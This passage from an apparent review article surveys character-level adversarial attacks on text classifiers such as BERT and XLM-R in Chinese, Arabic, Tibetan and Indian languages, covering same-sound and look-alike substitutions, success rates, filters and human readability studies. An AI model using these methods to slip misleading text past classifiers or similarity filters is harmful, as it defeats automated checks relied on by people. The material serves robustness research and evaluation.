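The attack never changes function words such as "but" and "I", and it never edits the same word twice. An optional filter also checks that each replacement keeps the text similar to the original. A multilingual sentence encoder turns the original and altered texts into lists of numbers, and the attack discards the replacement unless the cosine similarity of the two lists is above 0.9 (a value of 1 means they point in the same direction).

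Liu and colleagues compared four sources of replacements. The first two are adapted from English attacks, using Chinese or multilingual resources instead of English ones.

- **Synonyms** come from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by small units of meaning. The attack takes the five closest words.
- **Language-model guesses** come from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that fills in a blank in a sentence.
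- **Same-sound characters** have the same pinyin spelling. The published examples ignore tones, as when 死 (sǐ, "die") becomes 四 (sì, "four").
- **Similar-shape characters** share a component with the original.

A combined attack tries all four for each word. Liu and colleagues attacked 500 texts in each of two tasks. BERT classified online shopping reviews as positive or negative, and the related model RoBERTa sorted news items by topic. They call the second task entailment, which normally means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but its labels are topics such as sports and culture. Both models classified about 90% of the unaltered texts correctly.

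Four volunteers then rated 30 altered texts from each attack on two scales from 1 to 5. Consistency measured how well the original label still fitted the altered text, and fluency measured how coherent the sentence was. All the rated texts had passed the similarity filter. The ratings in the table are for the shopping reviews.

| Replacements | Success on reviews, no filter | Success on reviews, filter | Success on news, no filter | Success on news, filter | Consistency | Fluency |
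|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 81.20% | 56.49% | 74.94% | 75.00% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Language-model guesses | 53.67% | 48.03% | 75.40% | 75.79% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Same sound | 74.14% | 49.57% | 86.21% | 86.21% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Similar shape | 43.21% | 31.02% | 60.23% | 59.81% | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| All four combined | 96.00% | 87.50% | 98.16% | 98.02% | 3.13 | 2.94 |

The paper gives a 96.00% success rate for the combined attack on reviews in its introduction and 87.50% in its discussion of results. The table shows that the first rate is without the similarity filter and the second is with it. Only the filtered attack has human ratings, and they are poor. Its average consistency of 3.13 means that raters often doubted whether the original label still fitted. If the label no longer fits, the model may have been right to change its answer, and the attack has not really succeeded. Liu and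 colleagues suspect that the synonyms lowered the combined attack's ratings.

Some of the synonyms change the topic of the text. In a news item about the death of a Japanese animation director, the attack replaced "director" with a word for the leading player in an orchestra, and the model's label changed from entertainment to culture. Liu and colleagues explain that the models withstood common synonyms, so the attack often succeeded only with distant and unusual ones. This helps reconcile their results with the view of Zhang and colleagues, who left synonyms out because they thought them too weak against Chinese models that read single characters. Synonyms had the highest success rate of the four sources on reviews, but also the lowest ratings.

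Same-sound replacements had the best consistency ratings in both tasks, 4.44 for reviews and 4.43 for news, probably because readers can sound out the intended word. Liu and colleagues also note that picking the wrong character for a pinyin spelling is a common mistake in Chinese writing. In one review, they changed 不好 ("not good") to 部好 ("department good") and made a similar change to the word for "pungent". The model's rating went from negative with 99% confidence to positive with 89% confidence. Replacing 不 ("not") often had this effect, because it removes the clearest sign of a complaint.

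The filter cut the success rate of same-sound replacements on reviews from 74.14% to 49.57%, about as sharply as it did for synonyms. But the sentence encoder is itself a language model, and it may process a sentence with 部 in place of 不 as if it were about departments. The filter may therefore discard texts that people would easily understand. The volunteers rated only texts that had passed it, so the study doesn't show how many readable texts the filter rejected.

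On news, the filter made almost no difference to any attack. The same-sound attack replaced about half of the words with or without the filter. An encoder that scores two texts as nearly identical when half of their words differ is either insensitive to these changes or was not working as intended.

These attacks also change a larger share of the words than the best-known English ones. With the filter, the combined attack replaced 32% of the words in the reviews and 39% in the news items, while TextBugger changed less than 6% in long English film reviews. This is partly because the published Chinese examples are only one or two sentences long, so two or three replacements make up a large share of the words.

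Liu and colleagues then tried adversarial training, or further training on examples of the attack. They attacked the review classifier with 1,000 texts from its training data, then retrained it with the successful examples added. The combined attack's success rate fell from 96.00% to 77.75% without the filter and from 87.50% to 60.34% with it. The drop with the filter is about as large as in the HotFlip study of English. The paper's headline figure for adversarial training, 49.32%, is the relative fall in the success rate of the similar-shape attack with the filter, from 31.02% to 15.72%, although Liu and colleagues attribute it to the combined attack in the text. They do not report how well the retrained model handled unaltered reviews.

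### Arabic: letters that look or sound alike

*Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic* (Alshemali and Kalita, 2021) bases its edits on the spelling mistakes of people learning Arabic. Learners often confuse letters that look alike, and the paper sorts such letters into 13 groups. The largest contains ب (b), ت (t), ث (th), ن (n) and ي (y). The groups apply at every position in a word, including the end, where ن and ي no longer resemble the other letters in their group.

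The attack uses DeepWordBug's search method, which finds the most important word, tries every replacement that the groups allow, and keeps the most harmful one. A second version changes two letters in that word. Alshemali and Kalita used two word collections to discard any replacement that produced a real Arabic word, a step that English attacks rarely need. This filter did not catch every real word. In their main example, the attack changes ممتع ("enjoyable") to مميع, an ordinary Arabic word for a thinner, as in "blood thinner", and the model's verdict on a book changes from positive to negative.

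The attack had a large effect on all four models that Alshemali and Kalita tested, using 1,280 texts for each task:

| Model | Task | Accuracy on clean text | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | book reviews | 80.00% | 54.53% | 50.00% |
| CNN | book reviews | 82.00% | 61.10% | 56.40% |
| BERT | news topics | 90.00% | 67.50% | 65.00% |
| XLNet | news topics | 92.11% | 75.00% | 72.50% |

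The Bi-LSTM and the CNN are older types of network that look up whole words in a dictionary, like many of the classifiers in the early English studies. The words in these reviews average four letters, so one edit changes a quarter of a typical word. BERT's loss of 22.5 points to a single wrong letter is more surprising, because the articles it classified average 275 words. That is an attack success rate of about 25%. Alshemali and Kalita believe that most readers would still understand the altered texts, but their evidence is a study of people reading scrambled English.

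Laatyaoui and Saber found much smaller effects in 2026. They swapped plain consonants with similar-sounding "emphatic" ones, which speakers pronounce with the back of the tongue raised: س (s) with ص (ṣ), د (d) with ض (ḍ) and ت (t) with ط (ṭ), in either direction. If a word contained none of these letters, they added the letter alif at the end, where Arabic spelling sometimes requires a silent one. The classifier's accuracy on book reviews fell from 74.08% to 71.84% with one word altered, 70.86% with two and 69.23% with five. One altered word therefore caused errors on only about 3% of the reviews the model had first classified correctly.

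They also ran the look-alike attack of Alshemali and Kalita on the same model. It lowered accuracy by 4.28 points, nearly twice as much as their own one-edit attack but far less than the 17 to 25 points in the original study. The choice of model may explain part of this gap. Laatyaoui and Saber used a version of BERT pretrained on English text, whose vocabulary breaks most Arabic words into single letters, so one wrong letter changes one small unit of input instead of a whole word. Such a model is also a poor substitute for the systems that people would use for Arabic. Of the 696 altered reviews that fooled it, 219 also fooled AraBERT, a model built for Arabic.

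Twenty native speakers, given 15 seconds per review, noticed the alteration in 44% of 50 reviews with sound-based edits and 52% of 50 with look-alike edits. The look-alike attack, which did more harm, was also noticed more often, though with so few reviews the eight-point gap could easily be chance. The speakers missed an added alif in 69% of cases but an exchanged consonant in only 33%.

### Tibetan syllables and invisible marks

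Tibetan is written with letters, like English, but does not separate words, like Chinese. Its 30 consonant letters and four vowel signs combine into syllables under strict rules, and a small mark called a tsheg separates the syllables. An attack on words therefore needs a program to find where each word begins and ends, but an attack on syllables does not.

The first of two studies, *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2024), introduces TSAttacker, an attack that replaces syllables. It uses the search method from PWWS, which scores each syllable by measuring how much the model depends on it, rescaling that measure, and multiplying it by the damage that the best replacement does. The attack then replaces syllables in order of score until the label changes. The candidate replacements are syllables that occur in similar contexts, according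 to numerical representations of 7,652 syllables.

TSAttacker succeeded on 64% to 76% of texts across six classifiers, replacing an average of 1.6 to 1.7 syllables in news titles of about 16 syllables. It is closer to a synonym attack than to a character attack, because syllables with similar contexts need not look or sound alike. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" also often occur in the same contexts.

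A later attack, *TSCheater* (Cao, Gesang and colleagues, 2024), selects replacements by appearance instead. It draws 18,833 Tibetan syllables as pictures in the same font and compares them with a standard image-matching method. A syllable may replace another if they score above 0.8, where 1 means identical. One version of the attack replaces syllables, and another uses a segmentation program to find and replace whole words.

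They compared TSCheater with TSAttacker and with TSTricker, which uses language models to propose replacements. The next table shows results against Tibetan-BERT, a model trained only on Tibetan. The number of successful attacks is the drop in accuracy multiplied by the number of texts in each test set (927 news titles and 1,000 sentences that express an opinion). The last column gives the number of altered texts that passed a filter on the share of letters changed and that human raters then scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for acceptability.

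| Attack | Accuracy lost on titles (points) | Letters changed per title | Successful attacks, both sets | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 34.2 | 5.20 | 474 | 167 (35%) |
| TSTricker, syllables | 51.2 | 4.07 | 783 | 29 (4%) |
| TSTricker, words | 51.2 | 10.25 | 762 | 20 (3%) |
| TSCheater, syllables | 47.1 | 1.69 | 718 | 162 (23%) |
| TSCheater, words | 50.3 | 3.18 | 747 | 215 (29%) |

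TSCheater's syllable version did nearly as much damage as TSTricker while changing less than half as many letters. Cao and colleagues conclude that TSCheater is also the best of the three in human acceptance because it contributed the most accepted texts, but it had two versions in the comparison and many more successful attacks than TSAttacker. TSAttacker had the largest share of its successful attacks accepted. Even so, the filter and the raters together removed about two thirds of them, so the success rates of all these attacks greatly overstate how often they produce a text that people find acceptable.

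The two studies also show how much the measured edit distance depends on the unit. Both report that TSAttacker lowered the accuracy of CINO, a multilingual model, by 36.46 points on news titles. The attack made 1.64 edits per title counted in syllables and 5.06 counted in letters.

Cao and colleagues expect their look-alike method to work for other alphasyllabic scripts such as Devanagari, but they tested it only on Tibetan. Kaing and colleagues tested translation into English from several languages with such scripts (Bengali, Hindi, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai), though they used character noise rather than an attack. They explain that the English lists of look-alike characters did not help because a look-alike in an alphasyllabic script may be a different sequence of marks on the same consonant, and no table lists those. In the Latin script, a look-alike is usually another single character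 in the Unicode table.

They therefore collected the sequences from text on the web. They cut the text before each consonant, so that each piece was a consonant and its marks, drew the pieces as pictures, and blanked out the consonant to compare only the marks. In the strictest setting, one piece may replace another only if the pictures of their marks match exactly, so a reader should not notice the change. Besides repeated and reordered marks, this method found single signs that a writer can also build from two, such as a Khmer vowel sign.

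At the heaviest noise level, the translation systems failed almost completely, with BLEU scores ranging from 1.9 for Khmer to 4.1 for Burmese. These systems had little training data, so they were probably already fragile.

Kaing and colleagues then trained one set of systems on text with random insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, the usual method for Latin-script languages, and another on text containing pieces with look-alike marks. On heavily altered text, the look-alike training gave higher scores for Khmer (21.4 against 13.7) and Thai (18.7 against 14.0) but a lower score for Hindi (10.0 against 12.1). The Hindi score rose to 13.1 only when they also allowed replacements that looked slightly different, perhaps because the Hindi training text offered few exact look-alikes.

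## Can people still read the altered text in other scripts?

Most English studies assumed that people can still understand an altered text, and cited psychological research on reading misspelled words. That research is mostly about swapped letters in English. Hebrew readers have much more trouble with swapped letters, and when researchers attacked models for twelve Indian languages, some of the altered texts misled native speakers too.

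### What English readers can tolerate

In the early 2000s, a message spread online claiming that people can read a word with its letters in any order, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. It credited the finding to Cambridge University, where nobody had done such research. The message was jumbled in this way and was easy to read, but it used words that are easy to read when jumbled. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge, points out that "Cragdimbe Utinsivery" follows the same rule and is much harder to read.

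In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much swapping letters impairs reading. Thirty students read 80 sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. In the altered sentences, about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Where the swap was | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | |
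| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they had not understood a few of the words. So they could follow a sentence without recognising every word in it. Rayner and colleagues add that altering text probably impairs reading more than they measured, because they left short words and function words intact.

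Replacing letters slows readers much more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner letters ("pncblem" for "problem") and tripled when the new letters looked different ("prkylem"). Reading time quadrupled when different-looking letters replaced those at the start of the word ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also fell in every condition except the one with similar inner letters. Replacement is the main edit in HotFlip and one of the four in DeepWordBug, so the reassuring results about swaps do not apply to many of the edits that English attacks make.

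These reading difficulties make one of the rules that Abad Rocamora and colleagues criticised more defensible. The rule barred attackers from editing the first and last letters of a word, and readers find edits to those letters hardest.

### Letter order in Hebrew and Arabic

Velan and Frost (2007), in *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, tested people who read both Hebrew and English. Each sentence appeared one word at a time, for 200 milliseconds per word, and the readers then had to reproduce the whole sentence with correct spelling. In half of the sentences, three words each had two inner consonants swapped, as in "My sitser accused me of litfing some skitrs from her closet".

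The swaps had almost no effect in English but a large one in Hebrew. Perea, Gatt and colleagues repeated that experiment with 20 students in Malta and give the original figures in *Are all Semitic languages immune to letter transpositions*. Maltese is related to Arabic and Hebrew but uses the Latin alphabet and writes its vowels. The table shows how often readers correctly reproduced the words that had swapped letters in one version of the sentence.

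| Readers | Language of the sentences | Correct spelling shown | Swapped letters shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew-English bilinguals | English | 86% | 84% |
| Hebrew-English bilinguals | Hebrew | 84% | 59% |
| Maltese-English bilinguals | English | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Maltese-English bilinguals | Maltese | 81.0% | 81.5% |

The Hebrew result is probably due to the way Hebrew and Arabic build words. Most words combine a root, usually three consonants that carry the basic meaning, with a pattern of vowels and other letters that turns it into a particular noun or verb. The Arabic root k-t-b, which relates to writing, gives kitāb ("book"), kātib ("writer") and kutub ("books"). Many roots differ only in the order of their consonants. The Arabic words سبح ("swim"), سحب ("withdraw"), حسب ("calculate") and حبس ("imprison") contain the same three letters, and swapping the last two letters of "swim"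 gives "withdraw". A reader who paid little attention to letter order would often identify the wrong root, and because short vowels are usually not written, there are few other letters to help correct the mistake.

Two further comparisons help separate the effect of the script from that of the roots. In 2011, Velan and Frost repeated their experiment and added Hebrew words without a Semitic root, such as the word for "vase". According to Perea and colleagues, swaps in these words reduced reading performance by only about 4%, although the script was the same. So an abjad alone does not make swaps unreadable, and neither do roots, since the Maltese readers had no trouble with swapped root letters (libset, "she wore", became lisbet). Perea and colleagues think the Hebrew effect comes from having both a spelling system that omits vowels and words built on roots. They also note that Maltese forms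 few new words from roots and borrows many from Italian and English, so its readers may rely on roots less.

The 200-millisecond limit makes the task harder than ordinary reading. People who could reread a sentence would probably work out more than 59% of the altered Hebrew words. The experiment is good evidence that the languages differ, but weaker evidence of how much of an attacked Hebrew text people would understand.

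A different method, masked priming, gives similar results. Researchers flash a string of letters for a few hundredths of a second, too briefly for most people to notice, then show a second string. People decide as fast as they can whether the second string is a word. *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition* (2026) explains that in English, "jugde" speeds up the recognition of "judge" more than an unrelated replacement does. But in *Letter-transposition effects are not universal*, Velan and Frost found that flashing a Hebrew root with its letters swapped slowed people down.

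Perea and colleagues cite similar evidence from Arabic. Flashing a word with two root letters swapped didn't help people respond to the next word. When a root letter was swapped with a non-root letter, which keeps the root letters in order, people responded about 16 milliseconds faster. In that second case, though, the flashed word and the next word shared a root and were related in meaning, which may explain part of the gain.

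Some experiments point the other way. Kinoshita, Norris and Siegelman, in *Transposed-letter priming effect in Hebrew in the same-different task*, asked Hebrew readers only whether two strings were the same, which does not require recognising a word. Swapped letters then helped whatever the structure of the word. Boudelaa, in *Letter Transposition Effects in Arabic English Bilinguals*, describes the same split in Arabic, where swaps have an effect in matching tasks but not in word recognition tasks. Readers of Hebrew and Arabic therefore seem to see letter order as loosely as English readers do, and have difficulty only when they try to recognise the word. Recognition is the step that matters for attacks, because a reader who sees the letters but cannot recognise the word has not understood the text.

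These studies tested swaps, while the Arabic attacks by Alshemali and Kalita and by Laatyaoui and Saber replaced letters. Replacing a root letter keeps the others in order but may produce a different root. How well people read such texts is largely untested. Readers in Laatyaoui and Saber's study reported whether they noticed an alteration, which doesn't show whether they understood the word.

### Chinese, Thai and Korean

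Chinese readers tolerate some changes in the order of characters. *Character order processing in chinese reading* (Gu, Li and Liversedge, 2015) used masked priming with two-character words such as 嘲讽 ("taunt"). People recognised the word fastest after a flash of the word itself, more slowly after the reversed 讽嘲, and slowest after two unrelated characters, which were 126 milliseconds slower than the reversed form.

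In a second experiment, people read sentences in which one word changed just as their eyes reached it. Readers pick up some information about a word before they look straight at it, so the experiment tested how useful each altered form was as a preview. The reversed preview cut reading time by 50 milliseconds compared with the unrelated one. It made no difference whether the word had one meaningful part or several.

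Both experiments show that a reversed word is better than an unrelated one, but this is weak evidence that people can read it. In *Character Decomposition and Transposition Processes of Chinese Compound Words*, Cao, Yang and Yan (2017) showed people single characters for 30 milliseconds each. They could identify reversed words but did worse than with normal ones. Some words become different words when reversed, such as 蜜蜂 ("bee") and 蜂蜜 ("honey").

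In *The Effect of Transposed-Character Distance in Chinese Reading*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues tracked the eyes of people reading sentences with characters swapped inside three- and four-character words. Reading slowed more when the swapped characters were further apart and when one of them was the first character of the word. They also report that 72% of Chinese words have two characters. Any swap inside a two-character word moves its first character, so harmless swaps, which fall well inside a long word, are rare in Chinese.

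Because nothing marks the boundaries between words, a program that swaps neighbouring characters at random would also often swap the last character of one word with the first of the next. Gu, Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which swaps across a word boundary disrupted reading more than swaps inside one long word. They also cite a study in which people easily told apart characters such as 杏 ("apricot") and 呆 ("dull"), which have the same two parts in opposite positions. The tolerance for reordering therefore does not extend to the parts of a character.

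In Thai, which also has no spaces between words, readers are about equally slow whether a swap comes at the beginning or in the middle of a word, according to Winskel and colleagues (2012), cited by Gu, Zhou and colleagues. The first letter of an English word may stand out because it follows a space, but spaces cannot be the whole explanation, since the first character also had a special role in Chinese. *Flexible Coding of Morpheme Position Information in Tibetan Reading* (2026) reports similar flexibility in the order of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word.

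The evidence on Korean is disputed. Perea and colleagues list Korean among the languages in which a word with swapped letters still resembles the original, citing a 2009 study by Lee and Taft. Other researchers cite the same study to show that swaps do not work in Korean as they do in European languages. Korean spelling gives a reason to expect a difference. Swapping the n and the g in 한국 (hanguk, "Korea") gives 학눅, which changes both syllable blocks. A consonant at the bottom of one block and a consonant at the top of the next have visibly different positions, so a reader is less likely to confuse them than two letters side by side in an English word.

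Attackers in Chinese mostly replace characters and rarely swap their order, so the best evidence on whether Chinese readers understand attacked texts comes from the study by Liu and colleagues, in which volunteers gave same-sound replacements high ratings.

### Attacks on twelve Indian languages

Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations*, attacked models in twelve Indian languages and then asked native speakers of two of those languages to judge the results. Their attack ranks words much as DeepWordBug does, by how far the model's confidence in its label falls when a blank replaces the word. If hiding the word changes the label, the attack also adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the word's score.

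The attack then works through the words in that order, as Liu and colleagues' Chinese attack does, but changes only one character in each word. Ghosh and colleagues kept function words as targets, partly because no reliable lists of such words exist for all twelve languages.

They compared three sources of replacements:

- **Same-sound edits** exchange sounds that people confuse. A short vowel becomes long or the reverse, a consonant becomes another one made at the same place in the mouth (k, kh, g and gh, for example), or one s-like sound replaces another.
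- **Similar-shape edits** use lists of look-alike characters in nine scripts, which an expert compiled and linguists reviewed. They also swap the parts of conjuncts, which are consonants joined into one shape.
- **Random edits** replace a consonant with any other consonant, or a vowel with any other vowel.

Although the candidate edits are chosen at random, the method is still an attack, because the search picks the most important words and the most harmful of the candidates.

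In a Hindi example, the attack changed one letter in यह अब तक की सबसे बेकार बुक है ("This is the worst book ever"). It replaced ब (b) with the similar व (v), so that bekār became vekār, and the model's verdict changed from negative with 99.35% confidence to positive with 87.95%. In a Gujarati example, the attack replaced the letter ર (r) with the digit ૨ (2), which looks almost the same.

The four models were IndicBERTv2 and MuRIL, built for Indian languages, and the multilingual models XLM-R and mBERT. The table shows their average accuracy on the sentiment task, which was to tell positive texts from negative ones.

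| Model | Clean text | Random | Same sound | Similar shape | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 93.7% | 19.4% | 27.6% | 46.2% | 17–18% |
| MuRIL | 85.5% | 10.1% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 11–12% |
| XLM-R | 81.4% | 17.6% | 23.7% | 37.3% | 10% |
| mBERT | 63.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 20.8% | 7–8% |

For IndicBERTv2, these figures correspond to attack success rates of about 79%, 71% and 51%. The texts averaged between 19 and 30 words, and the attack typically changed one character in each of three to five words. The larger version of XLM-R, with about twice as many parameters, resisted all three kinds of edit better.

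Random edits did the most damage in every row, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the number of candidates. In the sentiment tests on IndicBERTv2, the attack had 3.7 to 6.3 random candidates per word, depending on the language, compared with 2.7 to 4.2 sound-alikes and 0.9 to 1.7 look-alikes. The ranking so far does not show that models handle look-alikes better than sound-alikes, because an attacker with a longer list of look-alikes might do as well as one with a list of sound-alikes.

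The second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. IndicBERTv2's accuracy fell from 71.4% to between 21% and 32% when the attack edited the first sentence, and to between 10% and 24% when it edited the second, which is only about half as long. The third task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. IndicBERTv2 was right only 56.5% of the time on clean text, and 49.8% in Hindi and Bengali, which is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. A drop from scores this low is little evidence of how robust the model is.

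### Differences between the languages

The next table gives IndicBERTv2's accuracy on the sentiment task in each language. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu are Dravidian languages, Bodo is Sino-Tibetan, and the other seven are Indo-Aryan.

| Language | Script | Characters per word | Clean text | Random | Same sound | Similar shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | 4.2 | 95.7% | 19.8% | 29.0% | 34.3% |
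| Marathi | Devanagari | 5.6 | 94.7% | 21.7% | 32.5% | 39.2% |
| Bodo | Devanagari | 5.8 | 85.9% | 10.9% | 13.8% | 30.1% |
| Bengali | Bengali–Assamese | 5.3 | 95.5% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 43.7% |
| Assamese | Bengali–Assamese | 5.3 | 93.1% | 17.1% | 23.0% | 44.9% |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | 4.8 | 94.3% | 18.4% | 26.8% | 38.1% |
| Punjabi | Gurmukhi | 4.2 | 95.0% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Odia | Odia | 5.4 | 93.2% | 20.0% | 25.9% | 46.3% |
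| Kannada | Kannada | 7.7 | 93.8% | 23.0% | 31.8% | 62.3% |
| Malayalam | Malayalam | 8.8 | 93.9% | 26.2% | 34.8% | 59.5% |
| Tamil | Tamil | 8.0 | 94.8% | 16.1% | 33.4% | 62.2% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 6.9 | 94.8% | 23.4% | 27.9% | 51.7% |

Languages that share a script can have very different results. Hindi, Marathi and Bodo all use Devanagari, but same-sound edits reduced the model's accuracy to 32.5% in Marathi and 13.8% in Bodo. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models saw little Bodo text in training, which would also explain their lower accuracy on clean Bodo text. They conclude that Sino-Tibetan languages are the least robust, but Bodo was the only such language they tested, and they tested it only in this task. Hindi was more vulnerable than Marathi in all three tasks. Bengali and Assamese, which also share a script, differ by less than three points in every attack result, too little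 to rank them.

The Dravidian languages held up best overall. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that long words are one reason, since one changed character is a smaller part of a long word. That fits the similar-shape results, where the model kept at least 51.7% accuracy in all four Dravidian languages and at most 46.3% in the others. But the two groups' scores overlap for random and same-sound edits, and Tamil has one of the lowest scores against random edits. Long words also give the attacker more places to try an edit. Kannada words had an average of 4.2 same-sound candidates, against 2.7 for Hindi words.

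Word length is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ghosh and colleagues ran a second attack that replaced whole words with synonyms, where word length should hardly matter, and the Dravidian languages were the most robust to that as well.

The script determines which edits are possible. Tamil uses one letter for both k and g and has no separate letters for breathy consonants such as kh, so it has few same-sound consonants to swap. In Tamil, same-sound consonant edits lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 94.8% to 92.2%, while vowel edits lowered it to 34.6%. An attack that relied on consonant swaps would therefore make a Tamil model look nearly immune. In most of the other languages, consonant edits did more harm than vowel edits, although Bodo and Malayalam were also slightly more vulnerable to vowel edits.

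### What Hindi and Bengali speakers understood

Ghosh and colleagues chose 50 Hindi and 50 Bengali sentences from the sentiment test for each kind of edit. Three university-educated native speakers per language labelled each text as positive or negative, and the majority decided. They also scored the grammar of each text, and how similar the altered text was to the original on a scale up to 1. For comparison, the last column of the table gives an automatic similarity score, explained in the next part, averaged over the altered texts in the whole test.

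| Language and edit | Right label, original | Right label, altered | Grammar, original | Grammar, altered | Similarity, raters | Similarity, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, same sound | 94% | 90% | 4.61 | 4.28 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Hindi, similar shape | 98% | 86% | 4.63 | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Hindi, random | 94% | 86% | 4.58 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Bengali, same sound | 91% | 82% | 4.16 | 3.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
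| Bengali, similar shape | 94% | 80% | 4.25 | 3.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Bengali, random | 98% | 68% | 4.28 | 3.38 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

After random edits, the Bengali raters correctly labeled only 34 of 50 texts, compared with 49 before. The same attack lowered the model's accuracy on Bengali by 77 points. If every text that newly misled the raters also misled the model, about two fifths of the attack's successes in Bengali were texts that people could no longer label correctly. Under the same assumption, the share is about a quarter for similar-shape edits in Bengali, a fifth for similar-shape edits in Hindi and a tenth for random edits in Hindi. Such texts should not count as successes of the attack.

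These shares are rough. With 50 texts, an observed 68% is compatible with a true rate from just over half to almost four fifths. The 91% figure cannot be a share of 50 texts, so either the number of texts or the way of counting must have been different for that result.

The raters' losses are still much larger than those in the English studies, where the crowd workers who labelled HotFlip's and TextBugger's altered texts lost less than two points. The English results are therefore not a safe guide to how well people can read attacked text in another script. But because the attacks differ, the comparison does not show that misspelled Hindi and Bengali are harder to read than misspelled English. The search probably adds to the raters' losses, because it picks the words that the model's prediction depends on, and people often depend on the same words. If someone cannot recognise the word "worst"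 in a one-line review, the rest of the sentence may not reveal the reviewer's opinion.

The good ratings for same-sound edits don't show that people can read the altered text, because the raters heard it as audio recordings. Their answers show only that people understand a slightly mispronounced word when they hear it. A reader who sees an unfamiliar spelling such as खखनो has to sound it out before noticing that it resembles the right word. Since only the same-sound texts came as recordings, their advantage over the similar-shape texts may come partly from the difference between listening and reading.

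### Similarity scores as a substitute for readers

Because raters are expensive, most studies use a program to check that an altered text still means the same. Ghosh and colleagues used four such measures. The main one is cosine similarity from LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder of the kind Liu and colleagues used to filter Chinese texts. Of the others, chrF counts the short character sequences the two texts share, BERTScore compares the texts word by word using a language model's internal representations, and the fourth compares how they sound. Ghosh and colleagues set the cut-off for an acceptable text at 0.6 after trying several values, and wrote that raters found the resulting texts hard to distinguish from the originals. But the raters' task was to label and score the texts, and the fall from 98% to 68% in Bengali is hard to reconcile with a cut-off that keeps changes imperceptible.

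The raters found random edits clearly less faithful than same-sound edits, by 0.10 in Hindi and 0.06 in Bengali. The LaBSE scores, in the automatic column of the table above, differed by only 0.003 in Hindi and 0.007 in Bengali across the three kinds of edit. In Bengali, LaBSE also ranked random edits slightly above similar-shape ones, the opposite of the raters' order. The average LaBSE scores in all twelve languages were between 0.905 and 0.972, so a cut-off of 0.6 probably rejected very few texts.

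A stricter cut-off would not solve the problem, because the scores are not comparable across languages. LaBSE's average was about 0.97 in Bodo and between 0.91 and 0.92 in Bengali, so a cut-off of 0.95 would accept the average altered text in Bodo and reject the average one in Bengali. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in similarity, since the attack changed a slightly smaller share of the words in Bodo and Bodo words are a little longer. But a model that has learned little about a language may also give a high score to any two sentences that share most of their characters, even when the differences change the meaning, so its scores could be highest in the languages where they are least reliable.

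Misspellings can also cause errors in LaBSE, as they may have in the encoder used in the Chinese study. The model may treat a harmless misspelling as a change of meaning, or miss a change that ruins the sentence for a reader. Which error is more common will depend on the script, the amount of training text and how the model splits unfamiliar words.

Measures that involve no language model have a different weakness. In its usual form, chrF ignores spaces and averages the share of matching character sequences at each length from one to six. Changing one character in "I don't eat meat" to make "I don't iat meat" gives a score of about 0.63. Changing one character in its Chinese translation, 我不吃肉, to make 我部吃肉 gives about 0.27, because the sentence has only four characters and every sequence of three or more contains the wrong one. A cut-off of 0.6 would keep the English sentence and discard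 the Chinese one, even though a Chinese reader could sound out the original.

The 0.9 cut-off that Liu and colleagues used for Chinese and the 0.6 that Ghosh and colleagues used for Indian languages are therefore not stricter and looser versions of the same test. To make a cut-off mean the same in two languages, researchers would have to collect ratings in each and find the score at which readers begin to give the wrong label. Fifty sentences per kind of edit are too few to find that score. In the Hindi and Bengali data, LaBSE's average scores barely differ between edits that readers coped with and edits that they did not, so a cut-off might not separate the two however many ratings were collected.

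## Are character-level and byte-level models more robust in every script?

A tokenizer splits text into units before a language model processes it, so how much a typo harms the model depends on what the units are. The English studies gave some support to the idea that smaller units, such as single characters or bytes, make a model more robust. But many Chinese models have always read single characters, and attacks on them still succeed. In a controlled comparison that included Chinese and Farsi, a byte-level model lost only slightly less accuracy than models with ordinary tokenizers.

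### How a typo breaks up a word

Most current models use a subword tokenizer, whose vocabulary contains tens or hundreds of thousands of frequent pieces. A common word is usually one piece, and a rarer word is split into several. Some early classifiers treated a misspelled word as "unknown". Few words are unknown to a subword model, but a typo can replace one familiar piece with several that have little to do with the word.

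*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "doctor" and the typo "doctro". The table shows how four models' tokenizers split the two strings.

| Tokenizer | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Aya | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| ByT5 (bytes) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

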